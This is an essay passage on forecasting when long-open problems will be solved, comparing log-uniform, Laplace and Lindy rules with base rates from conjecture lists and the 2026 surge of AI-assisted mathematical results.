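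Now suppose that people have spent effort x and failed, so D must be greater than x. Let b be the greatest difficulty that the observer allows. On a logarithmic scale, the remaining possibilities cover a length of ln b − ln x, or ln(b/x). Raising total effort from x to y would cover ln(y/x) of that length, which gives

chance of success by effort y = ln(y/x) / ln(b/x)

If b is 10,000 times the effort spent so far, doubling that effort gives a chance of success of ln 2 / ln 10,000, or about 7.5%. Raising it tenfold gives 25%. Each further doubling adds the same 7.5 percentage points but takes twice as much extra effort as the one before, so each additional hour of work adds less to the chance of success.

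The weak point is b, because the answer depends on it and most people would struggle to defend any particular value.

| Greatest difficulty allowed (b), as a multiple of effort so far | Chance of success if total effort doubles | Chance if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 7.5% | 25% |
| 1 million | 5% | 17% |
| 1 trillion | 2.5% | 8% |

The 30% test excludes the top row but not the trillion, since a flat distribution passes only if it covers a factor of at least about 2,150. Sometimes the problem sets an upper limit. A thief can always open a combination lock by trying every setting, so the effort that takes is a natural choice for b. Cotton-Barratt warns that the distribution then has a spike at b, because the slow method may turn out to be the only one.

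Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, advises against uniform distributions unless there is a real end-point of this kind. Adding the possibility that the problem is unsolvable shows why. Cotton-Barratt's formula leaves that possibility out, and a reader of the post asked how long one should expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter*. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model gives the chance of success if success is possible, and that one should multiply this by the chance that success is possible. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% belief that a problem is unsolvable, sets b at 10,000 times the effort so far, and watches further effort fail.

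| Total failed effort, as a multiple of the starting amount | Belief that the problem is unsolvable | Chance that the next tenfold increase solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 13% | 29% |
| 100 | 18% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0% |

With every failure, the observer grows more hopeful that the next push will succeed, until effort reaches b and the observer gives up completely. That makes sense for a lock with one setting left to try, but for a research problem it is an artefact of setting the upper limit at 10,000. The formula is therefore reliable only for efforts well below b.

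### Thirteen years open, thirteen more to come

Effort is hard to measure, so people often use elapsed time instead. Suppose a problem has been open for 13 years, about as long as researchers have studied adversarial examples. People commonly use three rules of thumb to estimate the chance that someone will solve it in the next 13. The estimates differ widely for young problems but are similar for old ones.

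| Years open so far | Constant rate of 1% a year | Laplace's rule, yearly trials | Lindy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 87% | 93% |
| 13 | 12% | 48% | 50% |
| 130 | 12% | 9% | 9% |

If an open problem has a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, its chance of being solved in the next 13 years is 1 − 0.99^13, or about 12%. The observer has to estimate the 1% from the history of other problems, and how long this one has been open makes no difference. Ignoring its age is a mistake if some problems are harder than others. Suppose half of all problems have a 5% chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 0.5% chance. The average starts at 2.75%. After 50 years, most of the easier problems have been solved, and the average for those still open is only about 0.9%, although no single problem has become harder.

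Pierre-Simon Laplace derived his rule of succession by imagining draws from an urn with an unknown share of black balls, with every share equally likely at the start. Applied to a problem that has gone unsolved for n years, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of a solution in the next year. For a 13-year-old problem, that chance is 1/15, falling to 1/16 after another year without success. The chance of 13 more years of failure is 14/15 × 15/16 × … × 26/27 = 14/27, so the chance of a solution within those 13 years is 13/27, or 48%.

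That answer depends on how we divide up the time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who use the same earthquake record but get different forecasts because one counts decades and the other counts years. Here, treating the 13 years as a single trial gives 33%, and ever finer slices bring the answer up to 50%. Each choice builds in a different starting belief. Counting single years amounts to having been 93% sure at the outset that a solution would come within the first 13. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that avoids slicing, in which a problem open for T years has a 1/(1 + t/T) chance of staying open for another t years. It gives 50% here, but they warn that it does badly when we had good reason to expect a long wait and haven't been watching for long.

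Early failures in ambitious research are usually weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable, because nobody should have expected success so soon. Davidson points out that Laplace's rule with yearly trials implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of work and 91% within ten. To avoid such high estimates, he chooses the first year's chance from what we know about similar projects. In the version he prefers, a first-year chance of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n years of failure. If N is 300, 13 years of failure lower the chance only from 1/300 to 1/313, and the chance of a solution in the next 13 years is about 4%.

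A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called this approach useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial", and certainly not one with a sensible probability. The objection to the term seems right, but the probability can be derived from a more natural judgement that people can at least argue about. For example, someone who thinks a field had a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years is committed to a first-year chance of about 1/181.

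**The Lindy rule.** The *Lindy effect* is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time, such as a book in print for three centuries, to last longer still. In the simplest version, a thing is as likely as not to last as long again, so the 13-year-old problem has a 50% chance of being solved in the next 13 years. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this is one of several rules with the same name. Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the effect, and Nassim Taleb, who popularised it, both set the average remaining life equal to the present age. Their version implies a 75% chance, because a few extremely long-lived problems pull the average up and most problems are solved sooner than that. A version based on a random walk implies 29%.

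Ord also explains why the effect doesn't require problems to get harder with age. Suppose a problem has a fixed solution rate k that nobody knows, and every value from 0 to some maximum K is equally likely. For a known k, the chance that the problem is still open after time t is e^(−kt). The average of this chance over all possible values of k is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which is close to 1/(Kt) when t is large. That halves whenever t doubles, which is the Lindy rule. Each year of failure is evidence against the high rates, so the observer's estimate of k falls even though the problem hasn't changed. The argument works only if very low rates are possible. If we were sure that the rate was at least 1% a year, the effect would fade with time.

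The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the same 50% differently, and his derivation helps explain why the Lindy rule is so much more optimistic than Cotton-Barratt's model. According to Ord, Gott starts with a log-uniform distribution over a thing's total lifespan, as Cotton-Barratt does for difficulty. Gott then gives long lifespans less weight, because if we observe the thing at a random moment in its life, we are less likely to see it this early when its lifespan is very long. With b at 10,000 times the present age, this adjustment raises from 7.5% to 50% the chance that the problem is solved before its age doubles.

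So a lot depends on whether now is a random moment. Gott tested the method on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the range he had given 95% confidence. The publication date had little to do with how long any one play would run, so it was a roughly random moment. But people tend to ask about an open problem for a reason, such as a new tool or a run of embarrassing failures, and then the moment is not random. Ord notes that the estimates can be poor even when the moment is random. Applied to people, the rule would predict one more year of life for a one-year-old and another 90 for a 90-year-old. Over a whole population, its predictions would be too high as often as too low, and usually wrong by a wide margin.

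All three rules also assume that someone will solve the problem eventually. Each would have given ancient geometers a 100% chance of eventually finding a way to trisect every angle with compass and straightedge, although no such method exists. An observer can correct for this by assigning some probability to the problem being impossible and updating it as attempts fail. Davidson started with a 20% probability that human-level AI was impossible, and the failures up to 2020 raised it to 23% under one set of assumptions and 50% under another. The results differed because he assumed a different number of real chances of success in each case.

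### "It's only been thirteen years"

People who work on a young problem often say that it is too early to draw conclusions. Fermat's last theorem took more than 350 years to prove, and the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is still unproven, so they see no reason to give up after 13 years.

Thirteen failures do barely change the estimate under Davidson's approach, but years matter mainly because people do work in them, and the amount of work per year varies enormously. Davidson asks what happens if we count attempts to automate human labour from 5000 BC instead of from 1956, when AI research is usually said to begin. That adds nearly 7,000 years of failure, but when Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, they amount to only 140 to 220 years at the average pace since 1956.

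Growth has the same effect over shorter periods. If a field's effort doubles every two years, about half of all its work was done in the last two. Thirteen years of research in that field amounts to less than three years of research at the current pace. Few fields grow that fast for long. Davidson cites growth of 4.3% a year for American research as a whole between 1930 and 2014, and at that rate half of all the effort falls in roughly the last 16 years. For AI he uses 11.4%, based on the number of published papers, and half of the effort falls in the last six years or so.

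This supports the claim that it is too early to judge, because the record of failure contains less work than its length suggests. But it also shortens how long that claim stays plausible. In the field that doubles every two years, the next 13 years would multiply total effort about 90 times. The log-uniform formula, with b at 10,000 times the effort so far, gives a 49% chance of success over that period, and the Lindy rule applied to effort gives 99%. Another 13 years of failure would therefore be much stronger evidence against solvability than the first 13 were. Ord's mathematics supports this, since the Lindy effect in calendar time disappears if the chance of success per year grows exponentially.

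A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applied similar reasoning to Gott's random moment. If the number of people asking when a problem will be solved grows exponentially, most of them ask shortly before the solution, and the median one is one doubling away from it. For the 13-year-old problem, that would mean a wait of two years rather than 13. I wouldn't rely on this for any particular problem, since many people also take up problems that turn out to have no solution.

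A problem can also become easier to solve over time without anyone working on it, because research on other questions produces ideas that apply to it. Dimitrov's key idea for the Schinzel–Zassenhaus conjecture came from a recent paper on a different question, and that paper wouldn't have appeared any sooner if more specialists had been working on the conjecture.

A problem's age can also exaggerate how much work people have done on it. In 1981, Erdős posed what is now problem 1102 on the Erdős problems website. According to Quanta Magazine, its page had no comments until October 2025, when Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support, left one. Within weeks, van Doorn had made progress without AI and persuaded Terence Tao that the argument was sound. When a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 supposedly open conjectures from the site, the model solved four and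 found forgotten solutions to nine more.

### When AI multiplies the effort

With AI labour, effort can grow much faster than elapsed time. Suppose AI raises the total effort on the 13-year-old problem a hundredfold in six months. The Lindy rule in calendar time gives a 4% chance of a solution in those six months, while the log-uniform formula, with b at 10,000 times the earlier effort, gives 50%. If the push fails, an observer who began with a 10% belief that the problem was unsolvable should move to 18%. That is a modest change for so much work, but the calendar-time rule would have justified almost no change.

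It is hard to tell whether the effort really rose a hundredfold. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that preprint submissions doubled in some areas in under a year. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists. Twice as many papers needn't mean twice as much work on the hardest problems, and METR says the value of the extra work is difficult to measure.

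Spending is an equally awkward measure. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, describes ten results that OpenAI obtained on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison puts the cost at under $2,000 each, though OpenAI's wording, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, could also mean $2,000 for all ten. Either figure is tiny beside the salaries of the people who had tried before. But as Willison notes, OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success, so we can't work out how often that amount is enough.

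The same model can also do much better or worse on the same budget, depending on the prompt. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, and got further when their prompts made the problem seem easier than it was. A thousand runs with the discouraging prompt might have looked like a huge effort but achieved very little.

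Copies of one model may also repeat each other's ideas, much as specialists with the same training do. If the overlap makes a hundredfold increase only as useful as a tenfold one, the chance of success in the example falls from 50% to 25%, and if every copy tries an approach that can't work, the chance is zero.

There is good evidence that AI sometimes uses approaches that are new to a problem. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the question in 80 years. The Landau–Siegel proof also used tools that specialists hadn't combined in that way.

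The Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for mathematical arguments that computers can check. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. The proof may contain a new idea that someone will eventually extract. Or it may have succeeded through more work than any group of people could have done, in which case earlier attempts failed because of too little effort rather than the wrong approach.

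These cases fit poorly with any model that gives a problem a single difficulty. Cotton-Barratt accepts that resources aren't all alike and that luck matters, but expects this to make little difference on average. That is reasonable while a field keeps the same mix of people and methods, but less so when a new kind of worker arrives. The usual approaches to Landau–Siegel zeros, for example, may have been unable to solve the problem, however much more effort went into them.

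Difficulty can also change while people are working. Within days of the unit distance result, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. That problem had become much easier within a week, although the effort others had spent on it was unchanged.

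## How often long-open problems have been solved

The constant-rate rule gave a 13-year-old problem a 12% chance of being solved in the next 13 years, assuming that about 1% of open problems are solved each year. The 1% figure comes from mathematics, because mathematicians keep better records of their unsolved problems than researchers in most fields. A conjecture has an exact statement and a recorded date, so if someone settles it, anyone can work out how long it was open.

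### Three estimates from the record

In a December 2010 *New Scientist* article, Arbesman and Courtland estimated when someone would settle P versus NP. They worked out how long 18 solved mathematical problems had stayed open and used the spread of those times to put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50%.

Readers soon objected that the sample left out unsolved problems. Suppose mathematicians pose ten problems, solve five of them within 40 years and make no progress on the rest for centuries. Someone who studied only the five solved ones would conclude that every problem is solved within 40 years, when only half are. Another critic pointed out that past solution times predict future ones only if conditions stay the same, but the number of mathematicians had grown enormously and their tools had improved.

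Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to meet both objections. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and dropped 16 whose dates they couldn't establish. Mathematicians had settled 60 of the remaining 144 by January 2012. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population, so the list contained many more young conjectures than old ones. To allow for this, Hisano and Sornette simulated catalogues in which conjectures arrive at a growing pace and each is solved after a random time, and looked for the distribution of times that best reproduced the real list. A constant 1% chance of being solved each year fitted about as well as anything else.

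This is weaker support for a constant rate than it sounds. Hisano and Sornette also tried three patterns in which the chance of a solution changes as a conjecture ages. They had too few data to distinguish these from a constant rate or from one another, so they kept the constant rate because it was the simplest. They also excluded waits shorter than 20 years, because Wikipedia's list seemed to be missing many conjectures that had been solved quickly. In their abstract, they warn that the data are too few and the conditions too changeable for a meaningful conclusion.

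Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a similar study by the research group AI Impacts, which collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose we follow ten conjectures. One is resolved at age 20, so 90% stay open past that age. Four others are still open but only 30 years old, so they count toward that 90% but not toward the figures for later ages. Of the remaining five, one is resolved at age 50, so 80% of those stay open past that age. The estimated share of conjectures that stay open past 50 years is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

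Applied to the real list, this method gave a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of all conjectures are still open 117 years after someone poses them. Hisano and Sornette's average wait of 100 years corresponds to a shorter half-life of about 69 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.01), assuming a constant 1% chance of solution each year. Their average is longer than the half-life because a minority of conjectures take several centuries to solve.

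| | Hisano and Sornette | Bergal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a solution per year | 1% | 0.59% |
| Half-life | 69 years | 117 years |
| Average wait | 100 years | 169 years |
| Chance that an open conjecture falls in the next 13 years | 12% | 7% |
| Chance that it falls in the next 50 years | 39% | 26% |

The two studies' results differ by a factor of 1.7. They aren't independent checks on each other, because both samples came from Wikipedia and contain only conjectures that people remember.

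Hisano and Sornette used the rate of 1% a year to give P versus NP a 41% chance of a solution by 2024. A 1% rate gives 41% over the whole 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the question, to 2024. By 2012, though, the problem had already been open for four decades, and the same rate gives only about an 11% chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years. Hisano and Sornette say that they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but the rate would have had to exceed 4% a year to reach 41% in 12 years.

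Nobody solved P versus NP by 2024. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, still called it the most famous open question in computer science on 30 November 2026, a week after AI systems had settled its algebraic counterpart. This outcome alone can't discredit the forecasts. It had a 50% chance if Arbesman and Courtland were right, 59% on Hisano and Sornette's figure and 89% on the corrected figure. It therefore favours the corrected forecast, an 11% chance of a solution, over the 50% forecast by a factor of about 1.8. That is weaker evidence than one team's failure provided in the example of the five-year project. If Arbesman and Courtland had given 50% to ten unrelated problems and all ten had stayed open, that would have been a one-in-a-thousand result and a good reason to reject their method.

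### Lists that someone fixed in advance

A list is a fairer test if its author chose the problems before anyone knew which would be solved. Mathematicians have drawn up several such lists, and METR counted the solved problems on five of them in its August 2026 note on the pace of discovery. David Hilbert presented 23 problems in 1900, which METR splits into 28 questions. Stephen Smale named 18 in 1998 as a successor to Hilbert's list, and the Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Ben Green's 100 open problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, have circulated since 2018. The Open Problems Project collects 78 problems in computational geometry.

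The last column of this table gives the constant yearly rate that would have produced each count by the end of 2025.

| List | Problems | Solved by the end of 2025 | Equivalent rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | 19 with a clear status | 12 | 0.8% |
| Smale | 18 | 4 | 0.9% |
| Millennium Prize | 7 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Green | 101 | 13 | 2% |
| Open Problems Project | 78 | 17 | unclear |

Nine of Hilbert's 28 questions are excluded because they are vague or only partly answered, or because mathematicians disagree about whether they have been answered. Three of the four rates are then between 0.6% and 0.9%, close to the estimates from Wikipedia. That agreement is encouraging, but the counts are so small that one more solved Millennium problem by 2025 would have more than doubled that list's rate. Green's list has the highest rate, probably because he compiled it as a working list for active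 researchers, while Hilbert and Smale were choosing problems for the coming century.

The solution rate for the Open Problems Project is unclear because METR couldn't establish when each problem joined the list. Solutions have become rarer, with 13 by 2010 and four since, as we would expect if the easier problems were solved first.

The counts changed quickly in 2026. In July, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Smale's list. The conjecture is roughly that a polynomial map must be reversible if it doesn't flatten space at any point. Alpöge's counterexample works in three dimensions and above. Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. On Green's list, the amateur Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled one problem, OpenAI settled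 half of another, and three mathematicians settled a third problem.

Then, in November, the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of the lists, was proved. On the day Alpöge announced the proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster solved the last version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on two of the lists and asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. They proved that the equations can break down even without an outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI had proved in September that this can happen with such a force, which Liu describes as a much easier case. Smale's list has therefore gone from four solutions in 27 years to at least seven, and the Millennium list from one to at least three. Hilbert's has gone from 12 to 13, if the Riemann hypothesis counts separately from the other questions about primes that Hilbert grouped with it. These increases overlap, since the Riemann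 proof adds one to each list.

Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems is a much longer list, but it is less useful for estimating how often open problems get solved. Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), counted 685 of its 1,105 problems as open on 31 October 2025. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), put the number at 652 by August 2026. The difference of 33 doesn't show how many problems were solved in that time, because Bloom keeps adding problems and people keep finding old solutions. Sawhney and Sellke found published solutions to ten problems that the site hadn't marked as solved. The problems also vary enormously in difficulty. According to Liu, problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

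### The break in 2026

djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and then checked which had been solved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

At a rate of 1% a year, about one problem on a list of 100 should be solved each year. The earlier history fits that rate fairly well, with fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years, or just under one a year. In the second half of 2026, 32 problems were solved, about 64 times as many as expected at that rate. Luck can't plausibly explain this, though the 32 solutions were not independent, because many of them came from a few companies' models.

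In two sets of AI results on open problems, only about a fifth were counterexamples, which can come from a fast search and don't require a deep argument. djbinder found that share among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. The share affects what earlier failures meant, because if a conjecture is false, failures to prove it were a good sign that a proof was impossible. In most of these cases, however, a general argument existed and people had not found it.

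Some of the results Liu lists were constructions that specialists had long wanted. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Since 2005, the smallest candidate size with no known example had been 668 rows. In August 2026, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, built one of that size, along with examples for the other eleven missing sizes below 2,000. Later that month, Alpöge used an internal version of Claude to answer a question Heinz Hopf had posed in 1947, showing that the six-dimensional sphere can carry a complex structure, which lets mathematicians do calculus with complex numbers on it.

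Specialists didn't foresee the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, even shortly beforehand. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. In 2006, Gasarch expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016, Gasarch predicted one by 2026, which turned out to be right. But by January 2026, after another decade of failed attempts, Gasarch expected to wait another 10 to 20 years. The proof came about seven months later.

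### Successes as a share of attempts

To estimate the chance of success on any particular problem, we need to know how many problems the AI systems tried and failed to solve, as well as how many they solved.

OpenAI's October release, with 372 results from about 4,000 problems, comes closest to providing this for major problems. Leech and colleagues note that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. About 234 problems, or 6% of those tried, therefore have full solutions, compared with 9% for full and partial results together. OpenAI also supplied a complete, computer-checked proof for 42% of the results. The company soon withdrew three others and repaired fourteen. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100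 to $1,000.

The 9% is a success rate per attempt, much like q in the formula for independent attempts. It can't be compared directly with 1% a year, because a company can make 4,000 attempts in a week or in a decade. The model failed on roughly 3,600 problems, and each failure is very weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. Someone who put that chance at 10% before the attempt should raise it only to 11% after the failure.

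Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is a more specialised system that writes proofs in Lean and improves them through an evolutionary process. It resolved nine of 353 statements from the Erdős list. Adamczewski and Bloom found that those nine came from seven problems, of which AlphaProof Nexus had unambiguously resolved four. The others were parts or variants of a problem, or depended on how one reads the wording. A problem's status can be just as uncertain when a person checks it. The 700-problem Gemini run found four new solutions and nine forgotten ones, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports five new and eight forgotten.

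AlphaProof Nexus did better on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, resolving 44 of 492. The DeepMind team had asked a model to pick conjectures that were interesting but not famous, and most had probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) then gave the same 492 conjectures to different solvers, ordinary language models with a few simple tools.

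| Problems tried | System and spending limit | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 492 integer-sequence conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 9% |
| The same 492 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, $50 each | 22% |
| The same 492 | GPT-5.5, $50 each | 26% |
| The same 492 | Claude Opus 4.8, $50 each | 30% |
| A random 100 of them | Claude Fable 5, $200 each | 44% |
| 353 statements from the Erdős list | AlphaProof Nexus | 3% |
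| 68 especially hard Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra, $300 each | 3% |
| The same 68 | Four other models, $300 each | 0% |

The model behind AlphaProof Nexus was only two or three months older than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the cost per success was similar. Anyone who used AlphaProof Nexus's 9% success rate as the base rate for these conjectures would have been wrong by a factor of three within a few months.

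Adamczewski also found that each tenfold increase in spending resolved about ten percentage points more of the conjectures. Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform model predicts this trend, because it assigns the same share of problems to every tenfold range of difficulty. If the trend continued, the 56% that Claude Fable 5 failed to resolve would take another 5.6 tenfold increases to resolve, and the first of these would resolve about 18% of them. The greatest difficulty, b, would then be about 400,000 times the present budget, or $80 million for a single conjecture. That is a huge extrapolation from budgets of up to $200, and the trend would level off early if some of the conjectures had no proof or disproof, but it is still a better basis for estimating b than most people have for an open problem.

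The 68 hard conjectures are at the other extreme. Bloom chose them as the most difficult and interesting ones still open in August 2026, after AI had already solved several well-known problems, so low scores are to be expected. The test also required every answer in Lean, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail to write it out formally. In September, OpenAI refuted one of the 68, the conjecture that the answer to the colouring problem for the infinite plane is five, by proving that five colours aren't enough.

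### What the old rates measured

The rate at which listed problems were solved, 1% a year, depended on the mathematicians of the period and the methods and computers they had, as well as on the problems themselves. AI has increased the number of attempts and, for many problems, each attempt's chance of success. Almost a third of the problems on djbinder's list were solved in six months, although most of the problems on the list are stated exactly as they were in 2025.

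At least 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in May 2026 could be settled despite decades of failure, though a pessimist could have argued then that most of the 100 were close to impossible. Those 32 had stayed open because people's methods were inadequate or, in some cases, because people hadn't put in enough effort. We don't yet know why the other 68 remain open. Next year's models may settle some of them, while others, including P versus NP, may stay open for much longer.

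The new rate is even less safe to project forward than the old one. If all 100 problems had been equally likely to be solved by the new systems, another six months at the same pace would remove 32% of the remaining 68, or about 22. If only 35 of the 100 had been within the systems' reach, three of those are left, and the next six months would produce about three solutions unless better models arrive. Both assumptions fit what has happened so far. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom hoped that the Erdős website would have an effect like this, with modern techniques clearing away the obscure problems and leaving a core of hard, interesting ones.

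It is also unclear what should count as the same solver. Liu describes Pharos, which organises many copies of a model like a research group with a leader. Using GPT-6 Astra, Pharos took 20 hours to find a new proof of a known theorem, the Hartshorne conjecture. A single copy of the model had failed to find one, even with guidance from an expert. But Adamczewski got no improvement on the integer-sequence conjectures from using a more elaborate system of agents, or from giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult. Perhaps organisation helps more with long proofs than with short ones, but there are too few cases to tell.

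A useful base rate for the next few years will need frequent counts of how many problems in a fixed set have been solved. Koucký and Rozhoň have begun this work for theoretical computer science in *TCS500 benchmark*, using problems in 35 areas that were all open on 1 January 2026. For each problem, they give the probability that someone has published a solution and record the earliest date they can find for that solution. Anyone who cites a solution rate from such a list will still have to specify the year.

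The acceleration hasn't reached every kind of problem at the same time, either. METR found a sharp rise in the discovery of software security flaws. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Over the same period, METR saw no clear change in seven long-running records for faster or more efficient algorithms. Three months later, OpenAI had settled one of the seven, the exponent for matrix multiplication, which had barely moved since 1990.

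### Flight, proteins, vaccines and fusion

Engineering and medicine have famous examples of long-open problems that were solved and of others that remain open. Powered flight was solved. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's government-funded aircraft had fallen into the Potomac River, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might be one to ten million years away. Langley failed again on 8 December, and the Wright brothers flew nine days later. They had discovered that the accepted figures for lift were wrong, measured better ones in a home-made wind tunnel, and worked out how a pilot could control the machine, a problem many of their rivals had neglected. Langley's failures were good evidence of flaws in his design, but very poor evidence that powered flight was impossible.

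Biologists spent about 50 years trying to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. From 1994 they tested their methods every two years in a competition called CASP, on proteins whose shapes the organisers kept secret. From 2006 to 2016, the best scores on the hardest proteins stayed at or below about 40 out of 100. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92 across all the proteins, which is roughly as accurate as laboratory measurement. Scientists now use such predictions routinely, but predicting how proteins move is still hard, and some proteins have no fixed shape.

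The search for an HIV vaccine has gone much worse. In 1984, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since run roughly ten large trials to see whether a candidate prevents infection. Only one, whose results came out in 2009, showed any protection, at about 31%. A South African trial of a similar vaccine was stopped in 2020 because the vaccine wasn't working. No regulator has licensed an HIV vaccine. But researchers have found another way to prevent infection by injection. In 2025, American regulators approved lenacapavir, a drug that people can take as two injections a year. In one trial, none of the 2,134 women who received it caught HIV.

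Commercial fusion is also unfinished after about 70 years of work, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

Two successes and two failures don't give a 50% solution rate, because I chose these cases for being well known. Four others could give any rate from 0% to 100%. Nobody in 1900 drew up a list of engineering and medical problems, like Hilbert's in mathematics, that we could now check. Even if someone had, we would struggle to date the solutions. The Wrights' longest flight on their first day of powered flight lasted under a minute, and it took them until 1905 to stay up for more than half an hour. Fusion researchers could claim success in 2022 if the standard is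 releasing more energy than the laser light delivered, but not if it is producing cheap electricity. A mathematician can also solve a problem with an argument alone, while a vaccine needs volunteers, factories and regulators. Even if researchers designed a promising HIV vaccine tomorrow, they would have to wait until enough people in their trial had been infected to tell whether it works.

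## Which problems and which failures get counted

Carefully compiled lists of problems can be as unrepresentative as a handful of famous examples. Records of open problems contain several *selection effects*, which are distortions that arise because the cases we see aren't a fair sample of all cases. These effects bias the records in different directions.

### Easy problems leave the list

Suppose mathematicians pose 100 problems in the same year. Ninety are easy, with a half-life of 5 years, and ten are hard, with a half-life of 200 years.

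| Years since mathematicians posed the problems | Easy ones still open | Hard ones still open | Share of open problems that are hard | Average chance of a solution in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 22.5 | 9.7 | 30% | 9.2% |
| 25 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 77% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 99% | 0.5% |

After 50 years, about 99% of the open problems are the hard kind. The solution rate has fallen by a factor of about 25, even though no individual problem has changed and the mathematicians are as good as before.

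This can make an observer too hopeful or too pessimistic, depending on where they look. Applying the first decade's rate of solutions to a 50-year-old problem will give far too hopeful an estimate. But someone who sees only the eight or nine unsolved problems may decide that the whole field is stuck, even though mathematicians have solved more than 91 of the 100. The remaining problems aren't impossible either, since half of them will be solved within another 200 years.

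Real problems can differ at least this much. After their benchmark run on 68 hard Erdős conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom let GPT-6 Astra try most of them again, with larger budgets and various settings. Over all its attempts, the model solved five conjectures at least once, succeeding in 14 of 20 tries on those five. It solved one of the five in all six tries. On 56 other conjectures, it made 172 tries and solved none. If every conjecture had offered the same chance, about 7% per try, the probability of six successes in six tries on a given conjecture would have been roughly one in seven million.

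A shrinking list can also hide progress. In January, Tao (2026) put the success rate of AI tools on the Erdős problems at one or two per cent, with nearly all the successes on the easier problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 3% on a benchmark of Bloom's 68 hard conjectures. That rate is only slightly higher, but reaching it on hard problems required a much stronger solver.

### Which problems people remember

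Solved problems make better stories than unsolved ones. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem for years, mostly in secret, announced a proof in 1993, learned that it had a gap, and repaired it a year later. There are books and documentaries about this. Someone who spent as many years on another conjecture and got nowhere is unlikely to appear in either. So the examples that come to mind most easily are of people who persisted and succeeded, which makes open problems look more solvable than they are.

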